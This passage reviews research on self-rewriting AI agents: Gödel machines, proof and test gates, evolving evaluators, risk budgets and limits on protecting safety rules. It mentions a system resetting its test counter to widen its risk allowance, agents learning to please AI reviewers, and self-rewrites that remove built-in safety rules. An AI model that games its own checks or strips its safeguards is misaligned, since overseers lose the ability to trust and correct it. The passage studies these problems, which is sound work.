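The objection is now much weaker. According to *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents*, a system called Goedel-Architect solves 99.2% of the miniF2F test problems. Despite its name, it isn't a Gödel machine, because people designed its method. By late 2026, AI systems had also proved long-standing open problems in research mathematics, and some of the proofs were checked in Lean. It's no longer reasonable to assume that a machine can't find a formal proof for a precisely stated mathematical problem.

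This makes some of the simpler rewrites more realistic. For instance, the delivery robot could use such a system to try to find the required proof that a faster sorting routine is equivalent to the current one. Given a correct description of the processor, it could also try to prove a limit on the running time.

The robot would have more trouble with a new traffic forecaster, because the forecaster's value depends on the traffic. When the robot's axioms understated the chance that a bridge was closed, it proved that a bad route was better, and a stronger prover would only have found that proof sooner. Better axioms have to come from observation, but observation can't prove that a probability is exactly right.

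Someone also has to write the goal as a formula. A delivery robot's owner may want parcels delivered quickly without annoying the neighbours, but a checker can only test a proof against the formula it has. If the formula counts parcels and ignores noise, a rewrite that makes the robot very noisy may still have a valid proof. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber call adding a proof searcher to an existing program "always harmless", because a faster computer can make up for the time the searcher uses, but they warn that a badly chosen utility function will lead the machine towards a poor program. The claim of harmlessness is convincing only until the first rewrite, after which it depends on the goal and the axioms.

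A stronger prover doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle either, since no prover can find a proof that doesn't exist. It may even make some target theorems harder to prove, because the machine has to prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, and a stronger prover makes continuing more valuable.

### Does any system meet the full definition?

| System | What it can change | What it requires before a change | What it lacks |
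|---|---|---|---|
| Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's language | Any program running in it | Nothing | A searcher that has proved a target theorem |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's tool | Nothing, since it only proves theorems | Does not apply | An agent with an environment and a goal |
| Amin's tower | The rules of its interpreters and gates | A proof that existing results stay the same | A goal, and proofs that changes are useful |
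| The Lean agents | Their instructions, tools and procedures | Basic checks that the new code runs, then selection by score | Proofs that changes are useful, and control over the model and the checker |

None of these systems is an agent that can rewrite all of its initial software and does so only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Amin's tower comes close in one respect, because programs can change the rules of its gates if they have the required proof. But the gates protect a property of the language rather than maximise a utility function.

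A small Gödel machine now looks feasible in a simulated world. Its designers would write the rules of that world, so they could give the machine true axioms about it. The world could be as simple as the one with the rewarding lever, where a short proof is enough. A machine in the real world would need axioms about surroundings that its designers only partly understand.

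## What is gained and lost when tests replace proofs?

Tests are much easier to obtain than proofs, so recent self-rewriting systems accept changes that do well in tests. These systems can adopt useful rewrites that a Gödel machine could never prove useful, but they also adopt some bad ones. A better rule for accepting changes can make a system less likely to reject useful rewrites or adopt bad ones, but no rule can eliminate both mistakes.

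### No gate can be perfect

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. They treat agents as programs. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or never halts. A gate takes an old program p and a new program q, and must always halt with "accept" or "reject". It should accept exactly when q scores higher than p.

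Let p be a program that outputs 0. Kleene's recursion theorem lets us write a program q that obtains its own text, runs the gate on p and q, and then acts as follows:

| Gate's decision | Output of q | The gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | It accepted a program no better than p |
| Reject | 1 | It rejected a real improvement |

The gate has to halt, so one of the two rows applies, and the gate is wrong in both. A different gate might judge this q correctly, but we can write another program of the same kind that the new gate misjudges.

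The result is closely related to Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out a program that decides, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The same trick proves the theorem. Suppose a program D could decide this, and let A be a program that has the property and B one that lacks it. We can write a program that runs D on its own text, then behaves like B if D outputs yes and like A if D outputs no, so D is wrong about this program.

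Once we fix p, "scores higher than p" is a non-trivial property of q. Moser and colleagues therefore acknowledge that their theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof also covers more realistic scores, such as expected reward in some environment, as long as the score depends only on what the program computes and at least one program scores higher than another.

They then weaken the requirement. The searcher no longer has to judge every proposal, only to find one improvement among a generator's proposals if there is one, and it may read the generator's code. Suppose the generator first proposes a program q and then proposes only copies of p. Let q run the searcher on this generator, then output 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, then q is no better than p. If it doesn't, q was the only improvement and the searcher missed it.

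Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 for every p and q. If it always halts, there are only finitely many possible sequences of coin tosses for each pair. An ordinary program can try them all, calculate the probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a perfect deterministic gate, which can't exist.

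Hiding the gate's code makes the bad case harder to construct, though the case still exists. A proposer may also learn to predict a hidden gate from its past decisions. The theorem applies only to procedures that a computer can carry out alone, so it doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

### Tests with a time limit

A perfect gate is possible if the score has a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within 1,000 steps. The gate can run the old and new programs for 1,000 steps each and compare the results. The earlier trick no longer works because the gate itself needs more than 1,000 steps, so a program that runs the gate can't finish in time. That program scores 0, and the gate rightly rejects it. Moser and colleagues show that a searcher can also succeed under such limits if it has to consider only a limited number of proposals.

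The difficulty is that we may care about more than the limited score measures. Suppose the delivery robot has to plan routes to ten addresses. Its test allows one second per route, although customers would happily wait a minute. The original program finds all ten routes but needs ten seconds for each. Every rewrite makes one route fast and gives up on another:

| Version | Routes found within a second | Routes found slowly | Routes never found | All routes found |
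|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The measured score rises with every rewrite, so the gate accepts all five, and the robot ends up serving half as many addresses as before. Moser and colleagues prove that such a chain exists for any even number of tasks. The programs in the chain don't refer to themselves or to the gate, so this failure is separate from the earlier one. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

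### What a proof gate misses

If its axioms are sound, a gate that accepts only proved improvements makes no false approvals, and it must therefore miss some real improvements. Suppose a gate searches all proofs of up to a million symbols for one showing that q scores higher than p. Let q run the same search about itself, then output 0 if it finds such a proof and 1 if it doesn't. If such a proof existed, q would output 0 and score no higher than p, so the theorem would be false, which sound axioms rule out. So q finds no proof and outputs 1, and the gate rejects a real improvement.

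A gate with a higher limit could accept this q, because a complete record of q's run proves that q outputs 1. But we could then write a new q for the higher limit.

Some improvements have no proof of any length in a given theory. A program can list every improvement the theory proves by generating all its proofs. But no program can list exactly the real improvements, because some of them replace a program that never halts, and no program can list exactly the programs that never halt. The list of provable improvements must therefore leave out infinitely many real ones, since a program could add any finite number of missing cases.

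A Gödel machine misses some improvements because it must also prove that a rewrite is better than continuing to search. The larger problem in practice is that nobody can write axioms from which to prove whether most changes help. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent built on one language model and hinder an agent built on another, and we can probably find out which only by testing it.

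### Rewriting the code around a language model

Most systems that run such trials consist of a language model and a scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, uses "scaffold" for the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Changing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo than changing the model.

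In *Gödel Agent* (2025), Yin, Wang and colleagues built an agent that uses a language model to rewrite its own logic while it runs. A prompt gives the agent a goal, but it has no predefined routine for improving itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists it among the systems that can edit even the procedure they use to make changes. Yin and colleagues report that it outperformed hand-designed agents on tasks in several domains. But the agent can't rewrite the language model, which makes many of the decisions about what to change.

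The tasks on which such an agent improves may also require different skills from rewriting code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, addressed this by making programming the task, so that an agent that gets better at its task should also get better at rewriting itself. Their system keeps an archive of agents, which begins with a single simple one, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
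2. The parent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

This gate is very permissive. Scores matter mainly for choosing parents and the best agent at the end. The permissiveness helped, because two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a gate that required immediate improvement would have excluded both.

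Testing is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues did it in stages. Each new agent first attempted 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real Python projects. If it showed that it could edit code, it attempted 50 more. It attempted another 140 only if it had solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the two best agents so far. After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent.

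The language model stayed the same throughout the run. The gains came from additions such as a tool that could replace a particular piece of text instead of a whole file, and a routine that made several attempts and had a model choose the best. The final agent's code also did better than the first agent's with another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of the tasks compared with 19.0%.

Self-modification seems to have helped, since progress soon slowed when the first agent made all the changes to later ones. Performance was also worse when the system had no archive and always built on its latest version.

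The scores used to choose agents can overstate the agents' ability. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages, the best agent's score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that scored well by luck, which probably explains part of the difference.

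### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that scores well may still be a poor starting point for further rewrites. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects agents to rewrite by the combined test results of each agent and all its descendants. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants.

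Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 5 of 20 each. A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, has then passed 22 of 60, or 37%. Agent B passes 8 of 20, but its two children pass 13 of 20 each, so its clade has passed 34 of 60, or 57%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to pick A as a parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to pick B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection is partly random, so that it also tries agents with few results so far.

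On two benchmarks, the clade estimates correlated at 0.78 and 0.63 with how productive agents turned out to be as ancestors. The measures that two earlier systems used correlated at 0.44 at most. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the best agent scored 56.67%, compared with 53.33% for the better of the earlier systems, and the search used less than half as much computing time. The final scores differ by only two tasks, so the saving in time is more impressive.

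Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true value of every clade could act as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, trials are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every rewrite uses the same amount. Schmidhuber's machine has a single lifetime, and every cycle it spends searching uses up part of that lifetime, so these assumptions remove much of the difficulty it faces. The true value of a clade also depends on future rewrites, so the system can only estimate it from past tests.

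In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tested this way of choosing parents on tasks not used in the search and averaged the results of twelve runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the selected agent solved 64.0% of the Polyglot tasks, compared with 57.4% for the starting agent. With GPT-4o, the score rose from 22.0% to 25.7%.

These gains are real but modest. Darzi and colleagues also tried 96 edits at most two steps from the starting agent and kept the one that did best on a small test. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the selected agent scored 60.6%, achieving about half the gain without a long series of rewrites.

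### Letting the evaluator improve

All these systems depend on a test they can't improve. Alex Iacob's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes a fixed test as a limit on how far such an agent can improve. Some tasks, such as writing scientific papers, have no automatic test.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluators evolve too. During each period, called an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents while the system develops rival evaluators. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the evaluators on a fixed set of cases with trusted answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject papers. If a rival does best, it replaces the old evaluator, and the system deletes all scores that depended on the old one.

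The trusted cases limit how much harm a bad replacement can do. If the system's estimate of each evaluator's accuracy on these cases is off by at most 2 percentage points, the new evaluator can be at most 4 points less accurate on them than the old one. But an evaluator that judges the trusted cases well might still reward the wrong things in new work.

| Task | Result with a fixed evaluator | Result with evolving evaluators |
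|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE programming tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot programming tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted by a panel of AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |

In the programming experiments, the agents had ordinary tests as well as the evolving evaluator, which reviewed their code. The DeepSWE agents used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. Without an evolved scaffold, the same model solved 68.8% of tasks at low effort and 83.0% at high effort. The result for papers is harder to interpret, because the writing agents learned to satisfy AI reviewers and human scientists might not think the papers had improved as much.

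AI reviewers can also be too lenient with work written by AI. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues rewarded later reviewers for rejecting papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and AI work.

The four systems differ in how much of themselves they can change:

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent | Its own logic, including the procedure that makes changes | The language model |
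| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's prompts, tools and workflow | The language model, the benchmark, and the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | The language model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The code of the agents, their evaluators and the agent that edits them | The language models, the trusted cases, and the rules for scoring and for replacing evaluators |

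By the definition of total self-reference, all four are fixed-code agents.

### A budget for mistakes

Yudkowsky wanted proofs partly because small risks add up over many rewrites. For example, if a test has a 5% chance of accepting each useless change, and the results are independent, it has an 87% chance of accepting at least one of 40 such changes.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with this by setting a limit δ on the total risk and dividing it among all the tests that will ever take place. One of their rules gives test number k the share

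α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With δ = 5%, the first test may have up to a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a change, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. These chances add up to at most 5%, however many tests follow. So there is at least a 95% chance that every change the system ever accepts is a real improvement.

The price is a larger number of trials. Suppose a change really improves the average score by μ, and we want the chance of missing it to be at most β. For one simple test, the following number of trials is enough:

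n > (2/μ²) · ( √ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β) )²

Each trial compares the old and new versions on the same randomly chosen task. For an improvement of 5 percentage points and a 10% chance of missing it, the numbers are:

| Test number | Permitted chance of a false approval | Sufficient number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 14,700 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 20,100 |

Later tests need only about twice as many trials as the first, so the budget affects the number of trials much less than the size of the improvement does. An improvement of 1 point needs 25 times as many trials as one of 5 points, or about 236,000 for the first test. An improvement of 30 points, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's over its whole run, needs only about 260. A system with a few hundred test tasks could therefore confirm its total progress but not most of the steps that led to it. Other statistical tests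 may need fewer trials than this one.

With too little testing, a system can accept changes that don't improve it. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposed changes to a numerical method. In 76.5% of the series, a gate that relied on eight comparisons per change accepted at least one change that brought no improvement.

The guarantee doesn't contradict the theorem about perfect gates, because this gate limits only false approvals. It may reject any number of real improvements, and even a system that never changes satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only for the declared score on the declared kind of task. If the delivery robot tests its rewrites on summer trips, the 5% limit doesn't apply to its performance in snow. The test compares a change only with the present version, while a target theorem also compares it with what further searching might find.

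Wu and colleagues also keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget where the system can't rewrite them. Otherwise, the system could reset the count k to 1 after every test and use the largest share each time. A Gödel machine may replace its own gate, but a system with a statistical gate would need a separate argument to justify doing so.

### When better scores make learning impossible

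A rewrite can improve an agent's score on past data and still damage its ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows that whether this can happen depends on the capacity of the set of prediction rules the agent can choose from. Capacity here means the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of examples for which every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers is matched by some rule in the set.

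Suppose each of the delivery robot's rules is a polynomial in the time of day, and the robot predicts that a street is congested whenever the polynomial is positive. A polynomial of degree 1 can only separate earlier times from later ones. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any pattern on 20 trips made at different times, even if coin tosses decided which trips met congestion. If the robot raises the degree whenever that improves its fit to past trips, it will eventually match all 20 perfectly without learning anything about the next one.

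Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can guarantee learning if and only if the full set of rules it might ever reach by rewriting itself has finite capacity. The guarantee is that a known number of examples is enough to get close to the best available rule, whatever process generates the data.

In one model, an agent changes itself only after proving that the change immediately increases its utility. Such a change can still reduce future reward, because utility may measure only the fit to past data. A Gödel machine's target theorem would account for that loss, but only if the machine's axioms let it predict the loss.

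As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for each rewrite:

- The new rule must have a lower error on separate validation data, by more than the possible sampling error plus a margin τ.
- The new set of rules must stay within a larger set of limited capacity, fixed before anyone looks at the validation data.

With high probability, every accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the robot starts with an error of 30%, the best rule within the limit has an error of 10%, and τ is 2%, the robot can make at most ten such rewrites. The limit on capacity works only if the agent can't remove it, or if every change to the gate preserves it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved how to protect the gate.

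The theorem is about a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. An agent without this guarantee may still learn well from the data it receives, and practical systems often do. The result is a good reason to test rewrites on fresh data, but it doesn't show that an agent has to stop growing.

### Is there an introspection threshold?

The systems described above improve their scaffolds without being able to inspect their language models completely. Zhang and colleagues, who used Kleene's theorem to build a self-simulating program, argue that this will limit how much such systems can improve. In the 1940s, John von Neumann suggested that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues conjecture a similar "introspection threshold". On this view, a system can keep improving itself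 without outside help only if it can simulate and modify a complete description of itself.

They support the conjecture with two theorems:

- A program with the right structure can turn itself into any other program through a series of working intermediate versions.
- A self-contained program that can calculate and carry out any edit to itself must contain a description of itself and the means to read it.

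Both theorems are about the ability to change, not the ability to improve. The proof of the first uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a procedure that goes through all possible texts. The second assumes so much control over the code that the conclusion follows almost directly. A program that can write anything anywhere in its own code, and leave the rest unchanged, must already be able to reproduce all of it.

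The claimed equivalence with the Gödel machine is also limited. Zhang and colleagues start with a general self-modifying program that has an evaluator and a modification procedure. They replace the evaluator with one that accepts only valid proofs of target theorems, and the modification procedure with Schmidhuber's proof searcher. The resulting program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine because it has the same essential parts. This helps relate the two designs, but it doesn't make language models into Gödel machines.

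Zhang and colleagues describe current language models' knowledge of themselves as partial and unreliable, and don't claim that these models have crossed the threshold. Some experiments found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can, while others found no such advantage. A model's numerical weights are also far too large to fit into the text it can process at once, and there is no established evidence that deployed models can read or control them.

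This limitation is real, but it is not necessarily a threshold. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score without access to its language model's weights. Its progress may stop, but weak tests or a weak language model could cause that as well as incomplete self-inspection. To support the conjecture, someone would have to compare systems that differ only in how completely they can inspect themselves.

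Zhang and colleagues also prove that if a program can rewrite all of its code, no safety rule written into that code is completely protected, because some series of changes removes it. An evaluator might refuse those changes, but it is also part of the code. They conclude that unconditional protection has to come from outside, for example from hardware that the program can't alter. Such a program may still keep its safety rules. A Gödel machine with sound axioms, for example, would keep a rule as long as it couldn't prove that removing the rule increased the machine's utility.
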